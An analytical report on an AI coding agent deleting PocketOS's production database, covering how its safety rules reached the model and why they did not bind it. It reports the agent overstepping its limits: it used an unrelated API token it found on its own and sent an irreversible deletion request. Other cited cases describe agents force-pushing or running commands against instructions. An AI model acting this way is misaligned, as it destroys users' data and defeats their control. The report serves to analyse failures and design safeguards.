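# Why explicit safety rules in PocketOS's Cursor project configuration did not stop the deletion

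## What happened at PocketOS and what is known about it

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software for rental businesses, mostly car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted its production database, the live store of bookings and customer records, with a single request to the hosting company Railway. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative", although his company had set it up with "explicit safety rules in our project configuration". Railway recovered the data within days, but it was still unclear why the rules had not stopped the agent.

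### The companies, the tools and the terms

Rental businesses use PocketOS to handle reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking, and Crane writes that some of them cannot operate without it. PocketOS ran its software on Railway's servers and kept its database on one of Railway's storage disks, which are called volumes. It also kept two copies of its system, a staging copy where its programmers test changes and a production copy that the rental firms use, so that a mistake in staging would not affect customers.

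An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files and run commands. The model itself produces only text. When that text contains a command, Cursor's software runs it on the programmer's computer, either immediately or after asking the programmer, depending on a setting. The software then returns the result to the model as text, and the model continues. The model's context is all the text it has at a given moment: the programmer's request, the files it has opened, the results of earlier commands and any standing instructions.

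Cursor's makers write its system prompt, which goes into the context before the user's request. Customers can add project rules, which are instructions for a particular codebase, and Cursor puts these into the context too. Crane's "explicit safety rules" were project rules. He says the agent broke both these rules and the system prompt: "Both safeguards failed simultaneously."

Cursor has since changed owners and names. In April 2026 it was a product of the American company Anysphere, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Later that year Cursor announced that SpaceX had completed an acquisition begun in April. On 30 November, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the tool is now Grok Build and retains its agent harness, the software that surrounds the model and connects it to files and commands. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents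 Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes the agent architecture as rebuilt. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and Grok Build in December may not behave as Cursor did in April.

### The deletion

Crane is the only source for what happened on PocketOS's side, and the press reports repeat his post. Railway can presumably tell from its own records that a request arrived and which token came with it, but it also depends on Crane's account for the earlier steps.

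The agent was working on what Crane calls a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning some login detail did not match what another part of the system expected. Crane does not say what the task was or which credential was involved. A programmer would normally correct the login detail or ask a colleague, but the agent set about deleting a Railway volume.

According to a reply that Crane later obtained from the agent and published, the agent had guessed that it was dealing with a staging volume and that the deletion would affect only staging. The model generated this reply after the event, in answer to an accusing question, so it is weaker evidence than a log would be. It fits the rest of the story, since the task was in staging and the volume turned out to hold production data.

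To delete a volume, the agent needed an API token, a secret string that lets whoever presents it send commands to an online service. According to Crane, the agent went looking for a token and found one in a file "completely unrelated" to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where its services appear, and Crane writes that he had no idea it could also delete volumes.

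According to Crane, the agent planned the deletion before it searched for a token, though he does not explain how he established that order. The order matters for judging the agent because, if it had found the token first, the deletion might look like careless use of access it already had.

The agent then ran one command. Crane published it with the token and most of the volume's identifier removed, and the same command appears in Railway's account of the incident, which Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote for the company's blog. With the address of Railway's server put into words, it reads:

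```
curl -X POST [address of Railway's GraphQL API] \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer [token]" \
  -d '{"query":"mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"3d2c42fb-...\") }"}'
```

`curl` is a common program that sends web requests from a command line. `-X POST` makes this a request that submits something to the server, whereas an ordinary page visit only fetches data. The address is for Railway's API, which uses GraphQL, a standard language for asking a server for data or telling it to change data. `-H` adds a header, a line of information about the request, which here contains the token. "Bearer" means that the server accepts the request from whoever holds the token, without checking who or what that is.

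The instruction to delete follows `-d`, which stands for "data". In GraphQL, a "mutation" is a request that changes data rather than only reading it. `volumeDelete` names the operation, and `volumeId` identifies the disk by a string of letters and digits. The line doesn't mention production, a database or PocketOS, so a person or program reading it would have had to look up the identifier to learn what was on the disk.

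Railway's server checked the token and deleted the volume. Crane says this took nine seconds. He later calls it "a 9-second API call", so the figure seems to cover only the request, not the search that preceded it. Railway's backups of the volume were no longer visible after the deletion.

When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, answered that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Yet the server had behaved as Railway's documentation described. *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warns that the operation will "permanently delete the volume and all its data". Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread about that loss, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that `volumeDelete` takes effect immediately, with no grace period. The 48-hour recovery window that Railway advertised covered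 only deletions made through its dashboard, the website where customers manage their services.

### Damage and recovery

Crane notified Cooper and a colleague publicly on X within ten minutes. He wrote that more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored its system from a three-month-old backup, the most recent one it could recover by itself.

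On Saturday morning, drivers arrived at car rental firms to pick up vehicles, and the firms had no record of who they were. Every reservation and new customer account from the previous three months was missing. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories at Stripe, the payment processor. Stripe was still billing his newest customers, but their accounts were missing from the restored database. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to clean up, and he had contacted lawyers.

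Most of this rests on Crane's word. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports an outage of more than thirty hours. In Crane's post, however, thirty hours is how long he had waited for an answer from Railway, and by then his customers were working again "with significant data gaps". None of the press coverage cited in this section, including Farrant's, quotes a rental firm. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* says its writer had seen no news of car rental disasters that weekend, but grants that it must have been "a huge pain" for PocketOS. There is no particular reason to doubt Crane here, because the losses he describes are what one would expect from a booking system whose data has gone back three months.

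The data came back at the very end of the weekend or just after it. According to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), Crane announced the recovery on Sunday 26 April. Farrant puts the announcement on Monday, and the copy of Crane's message in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) is dated 27 April. Time zones may explain the discrepancy, since a message sent late on Sunday evening in America would carry Monday's date in Europe.

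On Tuesday 28 April Railway published its own account, in which Abdelwahab confirmed that the customer was "back up with all their data". He explained that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, separate from the backups customers configure, in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. He said the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Railway also changed its API that week so that deletions requested through it can be undone for 48 hours, as they can in the dashboard.

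Crane's tone had changed by then. He told Leib that Cooper had stepped in "the moment he found out" and had the data restored within thirty minutes, and Cooper gave the same figure. The thirty minutes must have started when the two men were in direct contact, because PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days and, according to Crane's first post, Cooper had replied to him on X well before that contact.

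### What the parties have said since

Railway and PocketOS agree about the request and about the token's presence in a file on a PocketOS machine. They also agree that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but they describe the agent's access differently. In his statement to Leib, Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions. When critics on social media similarly said that PocketOS had allowed the agent too much, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. Both descriptions fit the facts, since the agent could read the file containing the token but nobody had given it the token for this task.

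Cursor and Anthropic, the two companies best placed to explain how the rules reached the model and what the model did with them, took no part in the public discussion at its height. Leib asked both for comment but had printed no answer from either by 29 April. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from them. For *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Live Science obtained a reply from Railway but was still waiting for one from Anthropic. These reports all date from the first days, so either company may have commented later.

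In his interview with Leib on 28 April, Crane said more about his attitude to AI than about the cause of the deletion. He said he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day. Of the safeguards, he said, "I thought we were protected." He also said that people had built every existing tool assuming a human would be involved in using it. In his original post, he had promised a separate piece on how far the model, rather than the products around it, was responsible, but the interview does not address that question.

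The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page lists the case as incident 1469, dated 24 April 2026. The entry uses "reportedly" for the deletion in its title and for the choice of model in its summary. That caution is appropriate because the entry was compiled from press coverage, and for the same reason it should not count as an independent source.

### The missing evidence

Five records would go a long way towards settling the cause. None of them appears to be public in full.

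| Record | What it would settle | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript of the agent's session | The order of the steps, how the agent obtained the volume's identifier, and what it had read about the volume and the token before it sent the request | The final command and the agent's later explanation, both from Crane |
| PocketOS's project rules | Whether any rule covered deletion through an outside service | Phrases in the agent's explanation; the one rule there about destructive commands concerns git, a program that tracks versions of code |
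| Cursor's system prompt as it stood on 24 April | Which of the quoted rules came from Cursor and which from PocketOS | Crane's remark that the agent's wording is "consistent with" both |
| Cursor's run mode at PocketOS | Whether a person had the chance to refuse the command | Nothing |
| Railway's log of API requests | The exact time, and whether the agent had first looked up the volume | Abdelwahab's confirmation that the request was authenticated and that Railway's API honoured it |

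The transcript is the most valuable of these because it could show whether the agent had read anything linking the volume to production before deleting it. If it had, it went ahead despite a warning. Otherwise, the error was closer to ignorance. The public evidence fits either explanation, and each calls for a different remedy.

The easiest gap to overlook in what is known is the run mode, the Cursor setting that decides which commands run by themselves and which wait for approval. In the Cursor forum thread *The cursor completely formatted my C drive*, a reply to a user who had lost the contents of a disk advises switching off "Auto-run mode" so that every terminal command needs confirmation. The request to Railway was a terminal command, so either the settings at PocketOS let it run unattended, or somebody approved it, or the setting did not work as described. Crane complained in his post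 that there was "No confirmation step", but he may have meant a check by Railway's server. The complaint comes directly after the command, and the phrases that follow it, about typing DELETE to confirm and about a volume containing production data, describe checks that the server could have made. Crane does not say whether Cursor showed anyone at PocketOS an approval prompt before it ran the command.

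## What the rules said and whether they covered the deletion

Two of the agent's rules are public because the agent quoted them in its reply when Crane asked for an explanation. One forbids guessing, and the other restricts destructive git commands. Neither mentions databases, volumes, web requests or API tokens, so it is not obvious that the deletion broke a rule.

### The two quoted rules

The reply opens with "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" in quotation marks, and the agent then admits that it guessed. The quotation marks suggest it was repeating text from its context. Cursor is unlikely to have put swearing in a commercial product's system prompt, so the line probably came from PocketOS's project rules. It could also have come from a message during the session. Crane published the agent's answer without his question. If the phrase was in that question, the agent first saw it after the volume was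 deleted.

The agent then quotes one of "the system rules I operate under": "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands (like push --force, hard reset, etc)", with an exception for when "the user explicitly requests them". Git stores successive versions of a codebase, usually with one copy on each programmer's computer and another on a shared server. A force push overwrites the server's copy with the programmer's own, even if that erases colleagues' work. A hard reset returns the files to an earlier version and discards every change git has not yet recorded.

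Coding agents do cause accidents of this sort. In the Cursor forum thread *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, a programmer describes asking only for the right syntax for a git command. The agent supplied it, then ran an unrequested hard reset, exactly the kind of action the quoted rule covers, and destroyed hours of work.

The rule fits the PocketOS case less well, because the agent deleted the volume by sending a web request with `curl` and did not use git. The agent wrote that deleting a database volume was "far worse than a force push", implying that a rule against force pushes must also forbid the deletion. This argument has some merit, but the agent made it after the deletion, and it goes beyond what the rule states.

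Some later versions of the story leave out the word "git". Near the end of his post, Crane refers to Cursor's "don't run destructive operations" rule, which is much broader than the sentence he had quoted. Cerbos' *PocketOS AI coding agent deleted a production database in 9 seconds*, published by a company that sells access-control software, says the agent was under orders never to run "destructive or irreversible commands" without approval. It also wrongly says that the agent "enumerated that exact rule in its confession". TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* keeps "git commands" in a subheading but presents the quotation as an admission that the agent had ignored its rules.

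### Where the git rule comes from

The wording goes back at least to September 2025, when Anthropic released version 2.0 of Claude Code, its coding agent and a competitor of Cursor. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares that version's instructions with the earlier ones. Version 1 had only a line against changing git's configuration, but version 2.0 had a list headed "Git Safety Protocol", which included a shorter form of the sentence that the PocketOS agent quoted. Anthropic was softening many other commands in the prompt at the time, turning "MUST" into advice. The comparison suggests that the stricter git rules were responses to real incidents.

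The full sentence was in Claude Code, word for word, by March 2026. *Claude Code Default Git Instructions* (david-crespo, 2026) reproduces the git instructions from version 2.1.69, and the sentence appears in the prompt for `/commit-push-pr`, a shortcut for recording changes, sending them to the server and proposing that colleagues accept them. By then, Anthropic had also replaced the two examples in its general git instructions with six specific git commands and added a reason, that unauthorised destructive actions "can result in lost work".

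It is harder to determine what Cursor's own prompt said. XortexAI's *Coding Agent System Prompt Analysis* compares captured prompts from Cursor, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. It describes Cursor's as "light on safety", with no git workflow and no scheme for classifying risky actions. But the makers of coding agents also put instructions in the descriptions of individual tools, so a rule missing from the main prompt can still reach the model. For example, *Claude Code System Prompt*, a capture of the main prompt from 9 December 2025, does not contain the git sentence, although Anthropic had introduced a form of it in September. The sentence was probably in the description of the terminal tool.

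*Cursor GPT-5 System Prompt*, a capture by adiasg, includes Cursor's description of its terminal tool as of 22 October 2025. That description has no rule against destructive git commands. However, it was written for OpenAI's GPT-5, six months before the deletion. *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior* (Breunig, 2026) reports that Cursor uses slightly different prompts for different models. Breunig also warns that captured prompts are not fully canonical, since many tools assemble them from fragments to suit the task. The October capture therefore doesn't show what Cursor sent to Claude Opus 4.6 in April.

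Cursor may well have borrowed Anthropic's wording for use with Anthropic's models. Other developers have reused this text. The Rust package *ai-agent 0.88.0*, for example, has the same "Git Safety Protocol" heading and several of the same lines. PocketOS could equally have pasted the sentence into its project rules. Conceivably, the model reproduced the sentence from its training data, in which case the sentence was not among the rules for this session.

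The rule about destructive operations seems most likely to have come from Cursor. The agent called it a system rule, and "the user" is how a toolmaker would refer to a customer, while a company writing rules for its own codebase would more naturally use "we" or "I". Crane also attributes the rule to Cursor, although elsewhere he calls the quoted rules "consistent with" both Cursor's prompt and his own company's rules. If the attribution is right, the order not to guess is the only one of PocketOS's "explicit safety rules" that the public has seen.

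### Whether the git rule forbade the deletion

The claim that this safeguard failed assumes that the rule forbade what the agent did. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The git rule was in the agent's context when it sent the request.
2. The rule applies to destructive actions in general, and git commands are only examples.
3. Deleting the volume was a destructive action.
4. Nobody had asked for the deletion.
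5. So the rule forbade the deletion.

It is hard to dispute that the deletion was destructive and that nobody had asked for it. Railway's documentation described such deletions as permanent, and both companies agree that the agent acted without being told to. It is unclear whether the rule was in the agent's context, because that depends on text that neither Cursor nor PocketOS has published in full. Even if it was, the rule covered the deletion only if it applied beyond git.

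Read literally, the git rule doesn't cover the deletion. The word "git" limits "commands", and "etc" refers only to other git commands, such as deleting a branch. In Claude Code, the rule's position supports this reading because it is part of a git protocol within the steps for recording changes. There are also separate instructions on risky actions in general. According to XortexAI, Claude Code's prompt distinguishes destructive actions, actions that are hard to reverse and actions that affect other people, such as posting to an outside service. Anthropic would probably not have needed these instructions if it expected the git rule to cover such actions.

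One can also reasonably read the rule by its purpose. Anthropic's stated reason for the reworded version is that such actions can cause lost work, which applies far more to a production database than to an afternoon's code. People generally follow instructions this way. An office worker told never to shred a client's file without asking would not feel free to erase the client's electronic records. On this reading, the agent's comparison with a force push is correct, and the rule forbade the deletion.

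The rule's purpose is unclear. It could be to protect the history of the code, to prevent the loss of anything valuable, or to keep the user in control of important decisions. The deletion falls outside the first and narrowest of these purposes but within the other two, and the wording doesn't show which one the writer had in mind. Interpreting the rule by its purpose also depends on what the agent believes about the facts. An agent that believes it is deleting only disposable test data can conclude that no valuable work is at risk.

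The literal reading better describes what the rule forbade. That doesn't excuse the deletion, since no rule permitted it and an agent working on a login problem should not need a written rule against deleting a volume. But a gap in a rule's wording needs a different fix from a rule that the agent understood and broke. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production*, a commentary on Crane's post, notes that the wording resembles Claude Code's and that the disaster had nothing to do with git, then concludes that the case proves system prompts are merely advisory. That may be true, but this rule is poor evidence for it, because an agent could have followed every word of the rule and still deleted the volume.

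PocketOS's unpublished rules could change this assessment. The agent wrote that it had "violated every principle I was given" and listed four failures: guessing instead of verifying, running a destructive action without being asked, acting without understanding, and not reading Railway's documentation. If these match four lines in the project rules, one of those lines forbade destructive actions in general, and the deletion broke it on any reading. But the list may be the agent's own summary of its conduct. The agent quoted a rule about git, which is slight evidence against a broader rule, since a general ban on destructive actions would have been more relevant to quote.

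### Four actions under each reading

The two readings come apart on some of the other things that an agent might do in the same situation.

| Action, if nobody has requested it | Git rule read literally | Git rule read by purpose, to prevent lost work |
|---|---|---|
| A force push | Forbidden by name | Forbidden |
| Deleting a staging volume | Not covered, because it is not a git command | Covered if the data would be hard to recreate; doubtful if it is disposable |
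| Replacing a mismatched credential | Not covered | Usually not covered, because somebody can put the old value back |
| Using an API token made for another job | Not covered | Not covered, because using a token does not in itself destroy anything |

The agent later said it had thought it was deleting a staging volume. A test database may take minutes to rebuild from a script, or it may hold examples that took weeks to prepare. Someone interpreting the rule by its purpose would need to find out which before deciding whether it applied.

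Replacing the mismatched credential, by contrast, was probably close to what the task required, and an agent that needed special permission for every such change would not be very useful. But a replacement can still do harm if a live service depends on the old value, and the git rule does not help distinguish a harmless replacement from a dangerous one.

Using the token was the most important step, because the agent could not have deleted the volume without it. A careful colleague would have asked before using a token meant for web domains to do anything else. But even the generous reading of the git rule does not cover this step. The rule would cover it only if we took its purpose to be keeping the user in control. That reading would also seem to forbid replacing the credential, and many other small choices people expect an agent to make, unless the user had specifically asked for them.

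### What "never guess" could have done

The instruction not to guess is not limited to one program. It could apply to which volume to delete, what the token could access and what the deletion would affect. By its own account, the agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and did not check whether staging and production shared the volume's ID. If that instruction was in the project rules, the deletion broke it.

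A rule like this can guide a model only if the model identifies its assumption as a guess. Before the deletion, the model may have generated the assumption about staging as a plain statement, in the same form as something it had just read in a file, with nothing to mark it as unverified. It used the word "guessed" in its reply, after the outcome had shown the assumption to be false. If the volume had belonged to staging, the same step might have passed for a sensible inference.

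An agent also cannot obey the rule completely. Almost every programming task rests on unchecked assumptions, such as that a function does what its name suggests or that a colleague's note is still accurate. An agent that stopped to verify all of them would never finish. So the agent has to decide which assumptions are risky enough to check, and the rule includes no guidance on that.

Anthropic has used narrower rules against guessing. The December 2025 *Claude Code System Prompt* tells the model never to "guess missing parameters in tool calls". Parameters are the values a command needs in order to run, and a missing one is easier to notice than a mistaken belief. Even this rule would probably not have stopped the deletion, because the request included its parameter, the volume's identifier, and Railway accepted it as valid. The agent was wrong about what the identifier referred to.

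A more useful instruction would require a visible action, such as looking up the volume and stating which environment it belongs to before proposing to delete it. The agent can do this whether or not it is uncertain, and anyone reading the session can check whether it did.

### A rule that covers the case

Users and commentators have suggested broader wording. XortexAI recommends that an agent always ask before deleting "files, branches, or database records", or running the equivalent of a command that erases a database table. This nearly covers the deletion, although a literal reader could object that a volume is a disk, not a record. In *Critical Bug Report*, a Cursor forum post about unwanted git commits, a user proposes requiring explicit consent for "API calls that modify external state". This plainly covers the request to Railway, but it also covers adding a web domain, so a company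 that uses its agent for jobs like that would face frequent requests for consent.

A rule for PocketOS's situation could combine the two ideas and deal with the token separately:

```
Deleting things and using credentials

1. Do not delete, erase or overwrite a database, volume, backup,
   cloud service or shared git history unless the user has named
   that item and asked for this in the current conversation.
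   This applies to staging as well as production, and to terminal
   commands, scripts, web requests and every other method.

2. A request to fix an error is not a request to delete anything.

3. Before asking to delete an item, look it up. Give its name, its
   environment, what uses it and whether a separate backup exists.
   If you cannot find one of these out, say so and stop.

4. Use only the credentials the user has given you for this task.
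   If you find another token or password, do not use it. Tell the
   user where it is.

5. If a credential is missing or does not match, report the
   mismatch and wait for an answer.
```

If the project rules had included this text, one could argue that they forbade the deletion without relying on an analogy. The first clause names volumes and web requests, and it treats staging and production alike, so it would have applied even if the agent had been right about which volume it was deleting. The third clause replaces a general order not to guess with a requirement for particular facts, which the user can check. The fourth covers the search for a token, and the fifth would have stopped the agent at the credential mismatch, before it had any reason to look for a token.

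The rule's fifth clause would interrupt the agent over login problems that it could safely have fixed, and a team that finds this tiresome may weaken or delete the clause. The rule also has gaps that better drafting cannot entirely close. An agent might run an existing script without noticing that it erases a database. It might also treat a token in the project's files as one the user has given it, since the user did give it access to those files. A longer rule could cover these cases, but it would probably miss others.

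Rewording the rules would also not have changed what the token could do or how quickly Railway carried out the request. And an agent may break a rule even when its scope is clear. In *Tell HN*, a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a Cursor user describes project rules that required approval before any git operation. He asked the agent, which was running a Claude model, to reorganise some changes and resolve the conflicts between them. It did so, then force-pushed without asking. The agent defended this by saying that a force push is expected after that kind of work. The user found this reasonable, but said it was exactly why he had wanted the agent to ask first.

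## How written rules reach the model and why they do not bind it

A better-worded rule would still have reached the agent as text in its context, as the git rule did. Cursor's documentation describes no step that checks the agent's commands against that text before they run.

### From the rule file to the context

Language models keep no memory between outputs, so Cursor has to supply a customer's rules every time. *Rules*, a page in Cursor's documentation, describes project rules as text files in the codebase's `.cursor/rules` folder. Customers can also use a file named `AGENTS.md`, a simpler format that other coding agents recognise too. A rule file in the folder can begin with a few lines of settings that determine when Cursor loads it.

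| Setting | When the rule enters the context |
|---|---|
| Always Apply | In every chat session |
| Apply Intelligently | When the agent decides, from a short description, that the rule is relevant |
| Apply to Specific Files | When the context includes a file whose name matches a pattern |
| Apply Manually | When the programmer mentions the rule by name |

PocketOS has not said which setting its rules had. Only "Always Apply" ensures that a rule is in the agent's context when it is needed. If a rule about deleting data was tied to the database files, it could have stayed out of the context while the agent worked on a login problem. Under "Apply Intelligently", the agent must judge a rule relevant before reading it. An agent that believes a volume is disposable test storage has little reason to open a rule described as protecting production data.

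A rule file's extension can also affect whether the rule reaches the model. Before the deletion, Cursor's page listed both `.md` and `.mdc` as valid extensions for rule files. In a later version, Cursor states that its software ignores plain `.md` files in the rules folder because they lack the settings. Either the software changed or the earlier page was wrong. If the page was wrong, some customers had written rules that never reached the model.

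An agent is unlikely to make up for this by looking for the rules itself. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested whether agents working on open-source projects consult the projects' policies on AI contributions. In 3.5% of runs, the agents opened rule files that their software had not already loaded.

When a rule loads, Cursor puts it "at the start of the model context". Cursor merges team, project and personal rules, and where they conflict, team rules take precedence, then project rules, then personal ones. The programmer's request comes after the rules, followed by the files the agent opens and the results of its commands. This material grows during a session, while the rules stay the same length. By the time the PocketOS agent wrote its `curl` command, the context presumably held an error about the credential and the contents of the file with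 the token, both more recent than any rule.

The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments it processes. Special markers show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, but these are tokens too. Writing "NEVER" in capitals changes the tokens but doesn't turn the sentence into a setting.

### From the model's output to the command

A language model generates its output one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the context and what it has written so far, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. A rule against deleting volumes makes outputs that delete volumes less probable, but not impossible.

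To run a command, the model writes a tool call, a block of text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its inputs. At PocketOS, the call presumably named the terminal tool and gave the `curl` command as its input, and Cursor's software extracted the command.

The project rules can affect only what the model generates. Once the model has generated a tool call, Cursor's software checks whether the call is well formed and whether the run mode allows it. Neither check uses the text in `.cursor/rules`, so neither can detect that a command breaks a project rule.

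Someone could build the missing comparison. *ContextCov* (2026) presents a program that turns an agent's instruction file into Python checks and runs them while the agent works. A language model does part of the translation and can introduce mistakes, and the checks can be no broader than the rules behind them. A check that applied the git rule literally would have blocked a force push but allowed the request to Railway.

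### How training gives instructions their weight

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to continue text. At that point it may respond to an instruction with another instruction, since lists of instructions are common in its training data. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) surveys how researchers changed this. Wei and colleagues trained a model further on more than 60 tasks, each described by an instruction, and it became much better at unfamiliar tasks. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on answers that people had written and then on people's ratings of the model's own answers. People preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model).

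Both methods adjust the parameters to make answers that follow the instruction more probable. Developers can measure how often the trained model complies on a set of test cases, but the training does not prove that it will comply in a new one. Even training aimed directly at compliance improves it only partially. In AdvancedIF, a test Kutomanov describes, an answer counted only if it met every requirement in a list. Training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to satisfy the whole list raised its score by 6.7 percentage points. The best model in that test, GPT-5, passed 77.9% of the dialogues.

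AI companies also train models to rank instructions by source, so that a developer building a product can set limits that users cannot easily persuade the model to ignore. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models in 2024, a developer's message should take precedence over a user's when the two conflict. The model learns this ranking from examples, as it learns to follow instructions in general, so it tends to follow the ranking but is not bound to.

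*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models of that time had only a weak tendency to put the system message above the user's. The study took 100 ordinary writing tasks and added pairs of contradictory requirements, such as at least 300 words and fewer than 50, with one in the system message and the other in the user's message. Given a single requirement, the six models met it in 74.8% to 90.8% of cases. When the two conflicted, the models obeyed the system message in 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average. Adding that the system requirement must always be followed raised GPT-4o's rate from 47.0% to 63.8% on the simpler prompts, but more than a third of its answers still didn't follow the system message.

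These figures are old and involve conflicts over details such as word counts. They may not apply to conflicts that affect safety, which developers have good reason to train harder on. Even a model that ranked instructions perfectly might still have deleted PocketOS's volume, because ranking settles conflicts between instructions, and nobody had instructed the agent to delete a volume. The rules conflicted with a plan that the model had generated itself while trying to finish its task.

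### What Cursor and Anthropic tell their customers

Cursor's documentation describes rules as "system-level instructions" that give the AI "consistent guidance". It also says that some teams use rules for internal compliance, and warns them that "AI guidance should not be your only security control". This warning was on the page before the deletion, so Cursor can fairly say it had told customers not to depend on rules alone.

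The sentence was easy to miss, though, because it comes at the end of a passage on team rules, shortly after the description of an option labelled "Enforce this rule". The option stops employees from switching the rule off in their own settings. It does not affect whether the model obeys the rule, but a manager who ticked the box could reasonably have thought it did.

Anthropic, which trained the model, calls the rule files in its own coding agent, Claude Code, "context, not enforced configuration" and says there is "no guarantee of strict compliance", especially when instructions are vague or conflict. Claude Code sends the files' contents as a user message after the system prompt, so a customer's rules lack the formal rank of system instructions.

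Anthropic's Claude Code documentation recommends permissions or hooks for anything that must never happen, where customers need "a guarantee instead of guidance". Hooks are programs that run at fixed points regardless of what the model generates. The documentation covers versions of Claude Code released months after the deletion, and PocketOS was using Cursor, but it is still the clearest statement from the model's maker that a written rule is the wrong tool for an absolute prohibition.

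### Lost instructions and broken instructions

In an earlier incident in early 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had an agent called OpenClaw sort her email. She had told it to get her approval before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox. The instruction had reportedly disappeared when the software shortened the agent's context.

Agent software does this because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. When a long session approaches the limit, the software replaces older material with a summary, a step known as compaction. If the summary omits an instruction, the model continues without it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reloads the project's main rule file from disk into the context after compaction, but an instruction that the user gave only in conversation may be lost.

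The other incident, in December 2025, involved Cursor's Plan Mode, in which the agent is supposed to plan before it changes anything. A user reportedly told the agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

Restoring the text would not have helped the Plan Mode user, since the agent had just responded to it. The model's acknowledgement of an instruction becomes part of the context and may make obedience more likely, but the model generates the next command separately, and Cursor's software does not make it follow its earlier reply.

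PocketOS looks more like the Plan Mode case. Cursor supplies its system prompt and any "Always Apply" rules afresh each time, so text that the agent could quote after the deletion was probably also there when it wrote the command. But Crane's question may instead have supplied some of the words, or a rule with a narrower setting may have loaded late. The git rule, if it was there, may also not have covered the deletion.

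### How often agents follow their rules

No published test measures how reliably Claude Opus 4.6 follows safety rules in Cursor. The nearest equivalent, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026), tested the same model in Claude Code. McMillan used a rule file to instruct the agent to begin every function (a named block of code) it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. A program could check for the comment, and the rule was so simple that misunderstanding could hardly explain a failure.

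Across 1,650 sessions, most with Claude Sonnet 4.6, no agent added the comment without an instruction in the file. With the same file, Sonnet 4.6 added it to 67.7% of functions and Opus 4.6 to 54.9%. The file had a large effect, but the agents still omitted the comment from about a third to almost half of the functions.

As with Plan Mode, the agent sometimes acknowledged the instruction and then broke it. Sonnet explicitly acknowledged the instruction in about a tenth of its sessions with a rule file, and 72.0% of the functions it wrote in those sessions complied, compared with 62.8% in the other sessions.

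Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. The odds of compliance dropped by about 5.6% on average with each additional function. At that rate, a 67% chance of compliance would fall to about 53% after ten more functions. The decline was uneven, and on one task the average trend was flat. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test.

None of this gives a failure rate for a rule like "never delete a database". Forgetting a comment is a harmless omission, and the model may treat a destructive command quite differently. Kutomanov's survey includes an experiment by Mittal in which models had to meet formatting requirements while solving other problems. Compliance fell sharply for requirements about the end of an answer but hardly at all for prohibitions. Safety rules are mostly prohibitions, so 54.9% is probably far too pessimistic for them. But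 McMillan's result does rule out the assumption that a model will follow a rule just because it is clear and easy.

In real projects, average compliance was similar, but agents followed most instructions either every time or never. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected rule files from 268 codebases, together with the changes that agents had made there. They used a language model to write a small checking program for each instruction that could be tested this way, and were able to compare 2,053 instructions with actual changes. The average compliance rate was 59.8%. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never.

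The measurements are rough. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes to check, and only 71.3% of the checking programs in an inspected sample were correct. The difference between "always" and "never" instructions still persisted among those with at least five relevant changes. The method also cannot test the kind of rule that mattered at PocketOS, because it examines finished code, and a request that deletes a volume leaves no trace there.

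### Long files, many rules and long sessions

Teams often respond to a broken rule by adding another, but a longer list may make each rule weaker. Anthropic advises keeping a rule file under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence. McMillan found no such effect between 25 and 500 lines, and the rule's position in the file made no detectable difference either. But the test measured a single rule in files that were mostly background material, so the result may not apply to files with many rules.

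The number of rules seems to matter more. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report containing up to 500 prescribed keywords. The best model included 68% of the keywords when given all 500. Newer models did far better in a repeat of the test, according to *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a 2026 blog post by Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems.

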